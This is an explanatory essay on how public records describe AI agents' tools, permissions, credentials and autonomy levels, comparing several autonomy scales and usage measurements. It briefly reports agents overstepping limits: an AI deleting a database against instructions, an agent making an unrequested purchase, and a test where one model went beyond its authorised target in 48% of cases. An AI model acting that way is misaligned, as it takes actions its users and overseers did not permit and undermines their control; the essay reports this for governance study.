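# Public records of what AI agents can access and do

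## What a public record of an AI agent is supposed to show

An AI agent is a system built around one or more AI models that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools. A tool is a function the agent can call to read from or change something outside the model, such as a browser, a terminal or a calendar. Companies now sell agents that fill in web forms, file expenses, and write and run code. People outside those companies have to decide whether to let these agents access their mail, their website or their customers' data. A public record of an agent is a published account of what it can access, what it can do there, and how much it does without a person's approval.

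Public records of AI agents take several forms. Researchers grade agents on scales of autonomy (the extent to which an agent acts without a user's involvement) and compile tables of facts about many agents. Developers publish machine-readable descriptions of tools, as well as system cards, which are long reports on the models and products they release. Governments and international bodies run reporting frameworks. The most demanding use of these records is to argue that an agent could not have done something because it lacked the access. That argument fails unless the record distinguishes several facts that everyday descriptions of agents treat as one.

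The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which stresses doing tasks independently on the user's behalf, with Anthropic's, which stresses that the language model directs its own steps and tool use. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* summarises the work of an OECD expert group, which reserves "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents. A public record can be useful despite this disagreement, because under any of these definitions the system has parts that the record can list.

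### The model and the software around it

A language model on its own only produces output, mostly text. Inside an agent, some of that text is a structured request, such as a call to a calendar function with a date filled in. The harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, checks each request against the agent's permissions, carries it out or refuses it, and adds the result to the text the model works from on its next turn. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this loop as plan, act, observe, repeat, and do not count a system without it as an agent.

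The model proposes an action, such as opening a file, and other software carries it out. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu (2026) divides this system into eight layers, with the model at the bottom and the user's controls at the top. One layer sets the conditions under which a proposed action may become an external action. Others determine which tools the agent has and how broad its credentials are, what information enters the model at each turn, and what survives an interruption. Liu offers the layers as a way to analyse agents and does not claim that they are a standard.

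Sources classify an agent's tools differently. Reid and colleagues put them in a separate "scaffold". Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness, the tools, and the environment. The environment is the product in which the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can access from there. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) treats the tools as part of the harness.

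Most of these differences are only in vocabulary, but one has consequences. Anthropic's four-part account places instructions in the harness along with guardrails. Its example is a harness that tells the model never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. An instruction is more text for the model to process, and the model may not follow it. A permission is a rule that software enforces whatever the model outputs. It allows a given use of a tool, blocks it or holds it for approval. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, describes two cases in which instructions did not prevent an action. In one, an AI system deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code. In the other, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase when its user had told it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask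 before taking irreversible actions. A record with the entry "asks before buying" would have described Operator's training correctly but misled anyone who took it for a permission.

### An office assistant, written down

An ordinary office assistant might read its user's email, edit documents shared with colleagues, and run code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, advertises a model that organises calendars, updates customer records and drafts summaries in the user's email. A user might ask the assistant to count the replies to an invitation and correct the headcount in a shared planning sheet. The model requests a mail search, which the harness runs with a credential that the user granted at set-up, and the replies come back as text. The model then writes a short counting script, which the harness runs, and finally requests an edit to the sheet. The harness may or may not pause for the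 user's approval before making the edit, and an outsider cannot tell which from the name of the product or the model.

An outsider would need something like the record below to know what this assistant can affect. The assistant and the entries are fictional. The fields largely follow Liu's proposal for what harness documentation should specify, with data and network access added.

| Field | Entry for the office assistant | What a vaguer entry leaves open |
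|---|---|---|
| Tools | Mail: search, read, draft, send. Documents: read, edit, delete. Code: run scripts in an isolated container | "Email access" covers reading and sending alike |
| Data | The user's whole mailbox; every document that colleagues have shared with the user | Whether colleagues' files come along with the user's own |
| Network access | Scripts can download packages from one repository and reach nothing else | Whether a script could do over the internet what no listed tool does |
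| Credentials | One access token in the user's name; the harness holds it and scripts cannot read it | Whether the agent has all of the user's rights or only some |
| Approval rules | Reading, drafting and editing run freely; sending waits for the user; deletion is off; an administrator can change any of these | Who sets the rules, and whether software applies them |
| Stopping | The user can halt a task at any step; every task ends after 50 steps; edits are reversible, sent mail is not | Whether halting a task undoes anything |
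| Logs | Each tool call with its time, inputs and result, kept for 90 days | Whether anyone could later reconstruct what happened |

The tools and approval rules together determine the assistant's action space, the set of actions that its tools and permissions allow. Its reach is everything it can read or change through its tools, including by combining them. Reach is harder to determine from the table because the rows interact. For example, if scripts had open network access and could read the token, a script could send mail without calling the send tool, so the rule that appears to require the user's approval would not apply.

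Much of this information has to come from the developer or the organisation that runs the agent. In Liu's comparison of existing systems, the products differed most on points that outsiders cannot see, including how many permission checks each tool call passes through and how firmly the system isolates the helper agents it delegates work to.

### Four facts about sending an email

Can the office assistant send a message to someone outside the company? The question has four answers, and each rests on different evidence.

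One question for a public record is what the model is able to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system is capable of something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *The Loss of Control Playbook* similarly describes capability as what the system can do under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and enough resources. By that measure, any current model can send an email, since composing one and formatting the request to send it are easy. Testers establish capability by experiment, and a failure is weaker evidence than a success because it may only mean that the tester did not get the best out of the model.

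A public record is also supposed to show what an agent's tools make possible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* uses "affordances" to mean the resources and opportunities in a system's environment that let it affect the world. For example, a system cannot use its ability to communicate by email without the infrastructure to send and receive messages. The distinction between capabilities and affordances goes back at least to Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), which places affordances between a system's absolute capabilities and its actual behaviour, and recommends auditing any proposal to change a system's affordances.

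Permissions can then limit what a system can do with its tools. In the playbook's example, a system can open a social media site and read posts but isn't authorised to publish one. A system can also have permission to post but no access to the site, in which case the permission has no effect. The playbook defines permissions by what the developers enable, but in practice other people set them too. Anthropic, for example, lets users choose whether to always allow each action, require approval for it or block it. A record of permissions therefore goes out of date quickly unless it also names who can change them.

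The agent's behaviour in use is a separate matter again. The office assistant might send a message when the user asked for a draft. Its user might approve every message without reading it, which Anthropic treats as a real problem because people sometimes tune out approval requests when they pile up. The approval rule would still be in force but would protect very little. Behaviour also varies between models. OpenAI reports a test of whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks go beyond their intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. If both models faced the same set-up, Astra could also have reached the forbidden targets, so its result reflects well on its behaviour but isn't evidence of a barrier.

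Published descriptions of AI agents often merge separate facts about what a system can do. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) proposes a governance framework that sorts agentic systems by "capabilities", such as executing code and altering the agent's own permissions. Several tools can give a system the same capability, so a list of capabilities is a better guide to risk than a list of product names. But an entry such as "code execution: yes" could mean that the model writes working code, that the product includes somewhere to run it, or that an administrator has switched the feature on. These facts can change independently, and the developer controls the first, the vendor the second and the customer the third.

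There is also a practical reason to record an agent's tools and permissions, even where its capabilities seem to matter more. *The Loss of Control Playbook* points out that researchers do not agree on which capabilities would let a system escape human control, or at what level. An organisation can record and restrict an agent's tools and permissions today without settling that question.

### Who would use the record

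The user of the office assistant decides which tools to switch on and which actions need approval. People seem to make such choices without understanding the system well. Lassiter and Bent describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what an agent could do. Some misunderstood when they had to take over, and some hesitated to give it instructions at all because they could not tell how far it would go.

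Buyers have more leverage and want more detail. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that practitioners asked for an "agent card" listing each agent's owner, tools, autonomy level and expected behaviour. Executives would use the card to see who is responsible for the agent and roughly how risky it is, while builders and security staff would use it to assess the agent technically and limit the damage it could do. The practitioners also wanted evidence of least privilege, meaning that the agent has only the access its task requires and does not inherit all of its human user's access. The office assistant would probably fail that check because it uses a single token in the user's name.

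Website owners do not choose the agents that visit their sites. A shop or a news site must still decide whether to admit, slow down or block automated visitors, and to do that it has to recognise them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a public table of 30 widely used agents, reports that most do not disclose by default, to users or to third parties, that they are AI. Even a good public record is little help to an owner who cannot tell which agent made a visit.

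Researchers could use a public record to compare agents with one another and over time, though Staufer and colleagues identify inconsistent documentation as an obstacle. Liu recommends that regulators and public purchasers require assurance about the harness, in proportion to risk, before an agent passes conformity or procurement checks. After an accident, an investigator would want the record to establish what the agent could have accessed that day.

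### From model cards to agent cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) started the practice of publishing a short standard document with an AI model. It proposed a card of one or two pages covering the model's details, intended use, test data, training data, performance, ethical considerations and caveats. The main concern was unequal error. Commercial face-analysis systems had failed more often on darker-skinned women, and buyers had no way of knowing, so the card was to report results by group. The paper's two worked examples were detectors of smiling faces and toxic comments. The card has no section on tools, credentials or approvals, and neither example needed one, because these detectors return scores and cannot act on them.

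The limits of model cards showed once companies combined models into products. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) observes that the same kind of image classifier may flag harmful content in one system and help recommend posts in another, and that a model card cannot show the difference. Meta's pilot system card covered the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) describes the general form of a system card as an overview of a system's components, how they interact, and how the system uses different pieces of data. Meta also foresaw that a system would change after its card was published and that too much detail could help an attacker. Both difficulties also apply to records of agents.

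A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023) used "system" to mean a model plus its safeguards, whereas Meta had used it to mean a working product. The card acknowledges both model cards and system cards in a footnote, and it counts use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as part of the system. But its subject is a single model, which OpenAI examined in an early version and in the version it launched.

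There is no settled format for documenting agents yet. Staufer and colleagues list a dozen documentation formats, from datasheets to safety cases, and write that nothing comparable exists for agents apart from the agent cards in their own index and its 2024 predecessor. This is slightly overstated, because *Policy Cards* (2025) had already proposed a machine-readable document of the rules that bind an agent in deployment. The paper argues that model cards and system cards describe a system without formalising those rules, and that agents built on the same model can behave differently under different constraints.

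A description of a model cannot replace a description of an agent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes models that are available through an office product, a coding product and a programming interface on which other companies build. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on three model families, so much of what distinguishes one agent from another lies outside the model. For example, the maker of the office assistant could change "send" from needing approval to always allowed without making anything in the underlying model's card false.

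The harness also affects how well the model performs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one model's results on a set of unfamiliar turn-based games under two harnesses. One carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, while the other preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The best score was 62.7% with the notes-only harness and 99.9% with the other. At the low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. Someone who saw only the 17.5% score might have concluded that the games were too hard for the model.

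## What levels of autonomy record and what they leave out

Two rows of the office assistant's record, the approval rules and the stopping controls, describe how much the assistant does without its user. An autonomy scale condenses that kind of information into one grade. Researchers have proposed at least nine such scales for AI systems since 2023, and the scales do not all measure the same thing.

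### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent by its user's role, using five levels, L1 to L5, each named after one such role. It defines autonomy as how far the developers designed the agent to operate without its user's involvement. That involvement can range from direct control to light supervision.

| Level | User's role | Who plans | Who acts | What control the user keeps |
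|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user | The agent carries out single steps, when the user calls on it or approves its suggestion | Control of the whole workflow |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both; the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it | Both, often in parallel | Can change the agent's work or take it over at any point |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent, taking the user's comments into account | The agent, for most tasks | Can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over |
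| L4 | Approver | The agent; the user can see the plan | The agent | Approves or refuses consequential actions, helps when the agent is stuck, and can set in advance which actions need approval |
| L5 | Observer | The agent | The agent | Can read the activity log and use an emergency off switch |

Suppose the user asks the office assistant to count the replies to an invitation, correct the headcount in the planning sheet and tell the caterer. At L1 the assistant mostly waits for the user to act. It might offer to find the replies when the user opens the mailbox, and it will add up the ones the user selects, but the user decides what happens next and writes to the caterer. The user also decides matters of preference, such as whether a "maybe" counts as a guest.

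As a collaborator (L2), the user gets a short draft plan, crosses out a step and keeps the job of messaging the caterer. The user and the assistant then work at the same time, and if the assistant starts miscounting, the user takes over the sheet. At L3, the assistant does nearly everything itself but asks how to count guests who replied "maybe" and whether children need a meal. The user replies by message and can ask for a recount.

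At L4, the assistant decides to count the maybes, corrects the sheet, drafts a message to the caterer and asks only whether it may send it. Feng and colleagues distinguish L3 from L4 with a similar example, in which an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from a report, while an L4 agent picks a format and asks for confirmation. The approval rules in the office assistant's record describe an L4 agent.

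An L5 version would do the whole job, emailing the caterer without asking and looking for another address if the message bounced. The user could read about it afterwards. Feng and colleagues write that the risks of L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions where user involvement would make the result worse, or where a closed environment contains the agent's mistakes.

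The word "user" needs care in a public record because Feng and colleagues define it as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI agent. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialist agent, so the chatbot is the specialist agent's user. An agent could therefore receive an L3 grade for consulting its user at every turn, even if no person took part after the first message.

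### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues' main thesis is that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and its environment. For example, a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one do a simple job alone. To support this, they describe one agent with a fixed model, four tools (navigating user interfaces, browsing the web, running code and writing documents) and a computer that it shares with its user. They then sketch how it would handle the same request, about the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, at each of the five levels. The sketches are not working systems, but they are enough to support the argument.

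The paper's proposed test of autonomy fits its thesis less well. In an "assisted evaluation", the tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it succeeds often enough, it counts as L5. Otherwise the tester adds the kinds of help typical of L4, then L3 and so on, until the agent passes. This measures the least help an agent needs, which depends heavily on its capability. If an agent could do all the tasks alone but its developer made it ask before each step, its design would place it low on the scale, while the test might place it high. A reader of a published level would need to know whether it was based on the agent's design or on this test.

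Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they define broadly as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In practice, agency depends on the agent's tools. In their example, an agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs calculations all day in the background of an application with nobody watching. An agent that has many tools but constantly asks for feedback would have more agency and less autonomy.

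The office assistant's administrator could change its autonomy or its action space without changing the other. Letting "send" run without approval would raise the assistant's autonomy without giving it a new tool. Enabling deletion, with the same approval rule as sending, would expand its action space but keep its autonomy at L4.

"Agency" is an awkward name for this second property because other authors use it differently. Reid and colleagues use it only for the capacity to pursue goals purposefully. They call what an agent can access its "action space", and they too distinguish it from autonomy.

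A level also does not record what keeps the agent within it. Feng and colleagues write that the constraints can come from the model or from the user interface. The assistant's L4 rating could therefore depend on a permission or only on the model's tendency to ask first. They concede that agents may struggle to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. They classify OpenAI's Operator, which made the unrequested purchase, as an L2 agent.

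### Scales that also grade access

Graded scales of automation are much older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea machines, and Parasuraman and colleagues later refined them, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents* quotes part of a ten-level version. At level 3 the computer narrows the choice to a few options, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto an action, and at level 9 it informs the human only if it decides to. The best-known descendant is the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for cars, which has six levels from no automation to full automation. At its level 3 the driver must be ready to take over, and at level 4 the car needs no driver under specified conditions. The driving scale doesn't need to record tools because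 every car has roughly the same ones, such as a steering wheel and brakes. AI agents' tools vary widely, and a scale built on the same plan leaves out that variation.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels and deals with access separately. Its autonomy scale runs from A.0, where a system acts only as its principal (the person or group directing it) dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. The levels in between rise mainly with the share of tasks the system can perform by itself.

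Access falls under a second property, "efficacy", which is an agent's ability to perceive and affect its environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions. They grade efficacy from E.0 to E.5 by combining the size of the agent's impact with whether its environment is simulated, mediated by people, or physical. A small impact in a physical environment and an intermediate impact in a mediated one both get E.3. An agent that can only observe gets E.0 in every environment.

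The environment categories fit office software badly. A "mediated" agent affects the outside world only through human intermediaries, and a "physical" agent handles tangible objects. An assistant that deletes a colleague's file fits neither category. The E.0 grade would cover an agent that reads a whole company's mail, as long as it changed nothing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as initial guidance and expect others to refine it.

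Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, offer something better suited to software. They keep Feng and colleagues' levels for autonomy and add a five-step scale of agency:

- Model-only: the system reasons over the text it receives and has no tools.
- Internal: it has safe local tools, such as a checker for missing fields in a form.
- Read-only: it can search outside sources but cannot change them.
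- Reversible writes: it can make outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts and pending records.
- Committed writes: it can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

In this scheme, reversibility is a property of the action, regardless of whether a user must approve it. Whether a payment can be undone depends on the payment system, even if a user approved it first. If developers add a draft stage before the final submission, the agent's own write becomes reversible, whatever the approval rules are. The distinction is useful because readers can easily mistake "requires approval" for protection against permanent damage, when a user can still approve the wrong payment and send the money.

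One of Safin and Balta's worked examples shows how hard it is to judge reversibility from a list of tools. An agent sorts incoming documents for a public organisation and emails each one to the responsible unit. Safin and Balta class the emailing as a reversible write because the recipients can catch mistakes. But the office assistant's record lists sent mail as irreversible, which is equally reasonable for a message to a stranger. The tool is the same in both cases, but how easily a mistake can be corrected depends on who receives the email, so reversibility is a property of an action in a particular setting.

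Safin and Balta give the same deployment two autonomy levels. They grade it L5 when the classifier is confident and the agent sends the document on without review, and L4 when confidence falls below a threshold and a human expert reviews the document. The designers considered requiring an expert to approve every dispatch but dropped the idea as the classifier improved.

Safin and Balta illustrate the combinations of the two scales with four configurations:

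| Configuration | Agency | Autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Low | Low | A person pastes in a document, gets a summary and carries it to the next system by hand |
| Supertool | High | Low | An official triggers each step, and the agent updates a record or sends a formal notice |
| Autonomous Monitor | Read-only | High | An agent scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard |
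| Transformative Agent | High | High | An agent files contracts from start to finish while a person watches |

Safin and Balta argue that the two properties constrain each other in practice. An agent that works alone gets fewer corrections, so its developers have to limit its access to what it can handle reliably. This seems right as a rule of thumb, though the curves they draw for it are a qualitative sketch and not based on measurements. They rate the Autonomous Monitor as low in risk because it cannot alter any official record. That is convincing for an agent that reads legislation, but less so for one that reads every employee's mail, and both count as read-only. Their definition of agency includes the data an agent can access, but the upper steps of their scale depend on what it can write.

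### What a system can do and what its owner allows

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) have a different complaint in *Separating Capability from Permission*, that a single progression of autonomy levels tends to mix what a system can do with what its owner lets it do. They work at ExxonMobil, where reviewers have to approve AI projects across the company. They compare an AI system to an employee who could do a task alone but still needs someone's approval.

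Their scheme therefore has two scales. Capability runs from C1 to C5. A C1 system returns a result when called, such as a label for an image, and a C2 system reasons well enough to advise. At C3 a system completes defined tasks with tools, at C4 it plans and completes open-ended workflows from a goal, and at C5 it could run a whole operation. Allowed autonomy runs from A1 to A5, with an informal name for each level:

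| Level | Informal name | What the organisation allows |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | The agent runs a bounded task each time a person calls it |
| A2 | Instructions on | The agent advises and people carry out every action |
| A3 | Eyes on | The agent carries out multi-step tasks under supervision |
| A4 | Mind on | The agent pursues a goal within fixed constraints and nobody approves individual steps |
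| A5 | Mind off | The agent makes and executes decisions within policies set beforehand |

Reviewers first assess a system's capability, which limits the autonomy level it can receive. A C4 system, for example, can receive A4 at most. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they lower the level until it is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the application. Zheng and colleagues expect most real systems to end up between A1 and A3.

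Zheng and colleagues' main case is a system that finds and repairs gaps in a large data platform fed by live readings from drilling sensors. A supervisor agent receives a request such as "find and fix data gaps" and passes the work to specialised agents. One detects the gap, another searches the job logs for its cause, and another launches a repair job. Each specialised agent is only C3, but together they break a goal into parts and carry it out, so Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4. This is a good argument against grading the components of a multi-agent system one by one.

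The company runs this C4 system at A3. A person monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can step in or reverse them. Without oversight, the repair job, which refills missing data, could corrupt other systems that depend on the data, lower data quality without anyone noticing, or waste a lot of computing time. Zheng and colleagues add that A2 would also have been workable, with the system recommending repairs and people making them. The company could switch between A2 and A3 without reassessing the system's capability.

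Two of the reasons given for A3 are somewhat in tension. One is that repairs are reversible, and the other is that a bad repair can damage data silently, but people can reverse only the damage they notice. Zheng and colleagues present the case as evidence that the framework manages risk effectively, but they report no error rates and no comparison with the same system at another level. The case does show how reviewers can reach a grade and explain it.

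In a second case, an assistant supports oil and gas engineers, who review about 20,000 unstructured reports a year. The assistant is C3, so the company could have allowed it to act under supervision, but it keeps the assistant at A2. The assistant analyses reports and makes recommendations, and engineers decide, which gives them a chance to catch mistakes. A wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well, and there is no external ground truth to check the output against.

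A public record is more informative with both grades than with either alone. An outsider who reads "C4, deployed at A3" learns that the system could run the whole workflow unsupervised and that the company has decided against it, but not whether any software would stop the system from doing so anyway. The data-engineering system does have some software of this kind. It carries the user's identity through to each tool, limits how many times an agent can loop, and keeps an audit trail that nobody can alter. The argument that the system could not have exceeded A3 would rest on those details.

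Zheng and colleagues also combine approval and reversibility in one grade, which Safin and Balta avoid. An action at A3 must have human approval, be reversible, or come with a way to limit the harm. An agent that asks before every change and one that makes reversible changes without asking can both be A3, so readers cannot tell from the grade whether a person approved a particular change.

### Whether the scales translate

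If the scales measured the same quantity, a reader could convert one into another. Staufer and colleagues try such a conversion in the AI Agent Index. They require included agents to have at least Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "intermediate autonomy" (A.3), which they state corresponds to L2 on the L1 to L5 scale. Kevin Feng, the first author of that scale, is also an author of the Index.

The definitions of A.3 and L2 do not match well, although the inclusion rule gives them as if they were one test. At A.3, the system can do most tasks independently and relies on its principal only for critical determinations. At L2, the user and the agent plan together and divide the work, and the user can take over at any time. A.3 looks more like L3, where the agent plans and executes most tasks and consults the user for expertise and preferences, or even L4. L2 is closer to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.2,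 in which the principal must stay engaged and ready to take control. An agent that splits the work evenly with its user therefore meets the L2 wording but fails the A.3 wording.

The scales don't match because they grade different things. Lassiter and Bent sort them by whether they grade the agent's task performance (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel), the agent's role (Morris and colleagues, 2023) or the user's role (Feng and colleagues). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels describe what a system *can* do alone. A highly capable agent that must ask before every step could be high on their scale and low on Feng and colleagues', and a table converting one scale to the other would not resolve this difference.

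Scales also use the same word for different roles. In Morris and colleagues' scale, "consultant" is the second of five levels above no AI. The AI is the consultant and plays a substantive part, but only when a person invokes it. In Feng and colleagues' L3, the user is the consultant and the agent leads. If a record listed an agent's autonomy as "consultant" without naming the scale, a reader couldn't tell whether the person or the agent was mostly in charge.

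Lassiter and Bent describe the OECD's scale as having four levels. At the second highest, the system acts on its own unless a human steps in to stop it, and at the highest it acts with no human involvement. L5, the top level on Feng and colleagues' scale, includes an emergency off switch, so it could correspond to the OECD's second highest level, depending on whether an off switch counts as human involvement.

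Even works that adopt the L1 to L5 levels change them slightly. Safin and Balta's L5 lets the person monitoring the agent intervene, whereas the original L5, from Feng and colleagues, only lets that person shut the agent off. An agent whose supervisor can correct it halfway through a task would meet Safin and Balta's definition but not the original.

Similar labels can also mean different things in different papers. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines levels A0 to A4 separately from an agent's permission to take part in an action, and does not present them as universal. *Soei* (2026) proposes levels 0 to 4 for coding agents. An agent earns each level for a class of tasks by meeting an evidence requirement, and loses it automatically if later results get worse.

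| Label | Scheme | What an agent does at that level |
|---|---|---|
| A.3 | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Can do most tasks alone, with its principal's input on critical decisions |
| A3 | Zheng and colleagues | Acts under supervision, with approval, reversibility or some other safeguard |
| A3 | *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | Takes consequential actions autonomously within set limits |
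| L4 | Feng and colleagues | Turns to the user only when stuck or before consequential actions |
| L4 | *Soei* | Merges and deploys code unattended, within a policy that people set |

A low autonomy grade is not always reassuring either. Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) proposes a scale from no autonomy to full autonomy. From the third level up, an agent can decide when to hand control back to a human. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies the scale to agents that send email, run shell commands (direct instructions to a computer's operating system) and manage files by themselves. These agents appear to reach only the second level, because they cannot reliably recognise when a task is beyond them. They get a low grade for lacking a safety-relevant skill, even though they have enough access to do serious damage. A reader used to Feng and colleagues' scale would wrongly take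 this grade to mean that a user is closely involved.

### Two agents at L4

The most obvious objection to publishing a single autonomy level is that it leaves out the agent's tools, the stakes and whether anyone can undo the results. One agent might rename files in a single backed-up folder and ask its user only when two names clash. Another might hold administrator credentials for a company's payment system and customer database, and ask its user only before payments above a certain sum. Both are L4, but a mistake by the first would take a few minutes to fix, while the second could empty an account or expose thousands of people's data.

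Feng and colleagues can fairly reply that they meant the scale to record only the user's role. In their example, they hold the tools and environment constant so that the level does not depend on them, and they describe autonomy and agency as separate levers for governance. Their proposed autonomy certificates would tie a level to a specified set of tools and a specified environment. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), which proposes a measure of self-directed behaviour, likewise describes their levels as a design decision about the interface for specific tasks.

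*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies the same caution. It grades scientific AI systems from 0 to 5 by how much humans intervene, and requires separate reporting of capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk. Under this approach, the two L4 agents would have the same grade but differ in several of the other entries.

The reply successfully defends the scale, but it does not help anyone who publishes the level alone or treats it as a measure of risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts L1 to L5 in a method for sorting agents by risk, and explains that risk assessment has to consider how much freedom an agent has in its surroundings. That freedom depends on tools and permissions as well as on the user's role. Feng and colleagues themselves warn against ranking risk by level. They write that an L4 agent that can earn money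 on its own after one simple approval from its user has similar risks to an L5 agent that needs no approval.

The scale also cannot be completely independent of tools. An L4 agent differs from an L5 agent largely in that it seeks approval for consequential actions and help when it is stuck. The calculator agent has no consequential actions to take, so unless it got stuck, an observer could not tell the L4 version from the L5 version. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a new tool for changing a database would create new occasions for asking the user. Adding a tool can therefore change how an agent behaves even if its level stays the same.

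*Mind The Gap* (2026) goes further and argues that the EU's AI Act, the US standards agency NIST and Singapore's framework are all wrong to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, because the real difference between systems is in their architecture. This criticism applies less to Feng and colleagues' scale than to a vague phrase like "varying levels of autonomy", because each level on the scale requires particular controls that an outsider could look for, such as a way for the user to take over at L2 or an off switch at L5. But those controls concern the user's part in the work. The architecture also includes credentials, network access and the software that carries out tool calls, which the level doesn't record.

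For the same reason, a low autonomy level is poor evidence that an agent lacked access. Safin and Balta's Supertool can update official records and send formal notices, but it is graded L1 because an official triggers every step. If a record turned out to be wrong, that grade would be some evidence that a person had asked for the change, but not that the agent was unable to make it.

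## Autonomy as designed and autonomy in use

An autonomy level describes how a developer set up an agent, but users of the same product can let it do more or less on its own. If the office assistant's user switches on automatic approval for sending, this L4 agent runs much like an L5 one. If the user approves every message without reading it, the assistant is still classed as L4, but its messages get no more scrutiny than they would at L5. The user could also set the assistant to start whenever an email arrives, even at night. Approval requests would then wait until someone woke up, which gives people who run agents this way a strong reason to approve actions in advance.

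Users can also lower an agent's autonomy. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four coding sessions in parallel and checks on them only when he needs to. When the work affects other teams, such as when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he switches to an interactive mode and checks its work first.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tries to measure autonomy in use with data from two sources. One is Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. The other is its public API, which thousands of customers use to build their own agents. Anthropic cannot reliably group those customers' requests into sessions, so it analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls one at a time.

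Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it and infers that models could handle more autonomy than users give them. Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a faster model can finish the same work sooner without closer supervision.

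As users gained experience with the agent, they turned on full automatic approval more often, from roughly 20% of sessions among those with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It therefore argues that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to intervene, rather than require approval of every action.

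This interpretation is plausible for coding. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), which suggests that those users were paying attention. Anthropic concedes that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The argument is weaker for actions that are immediate and irreversible. A programmer can stop a long rewrite halfway, but the office assistant's user notices a bad email only after it has been sent.

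The agent also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason it stopped was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. These stops depend partly on the model's behaviour, so a new model could stop less often even if the permissions stayed the same.

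For the customers' agents, Anthropic had Claude classify each tool call. About 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, ranging from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, although that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none, for example when an agent was moderating a user's message. The figures for human involvement are therefore upper bounds, and being involved is a much looser standard than approving the action.

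The groups of calls that Claude scored highest for autonomy included routine system health checks, automatic meeting reminders, and monitoring an inbox to alert staff to urgent messages. Agents can do this work with nobody present. Those groups scored between 7.5 and 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy but below 2 for risk, so high autonomy in use does not necessarily mean high risk.

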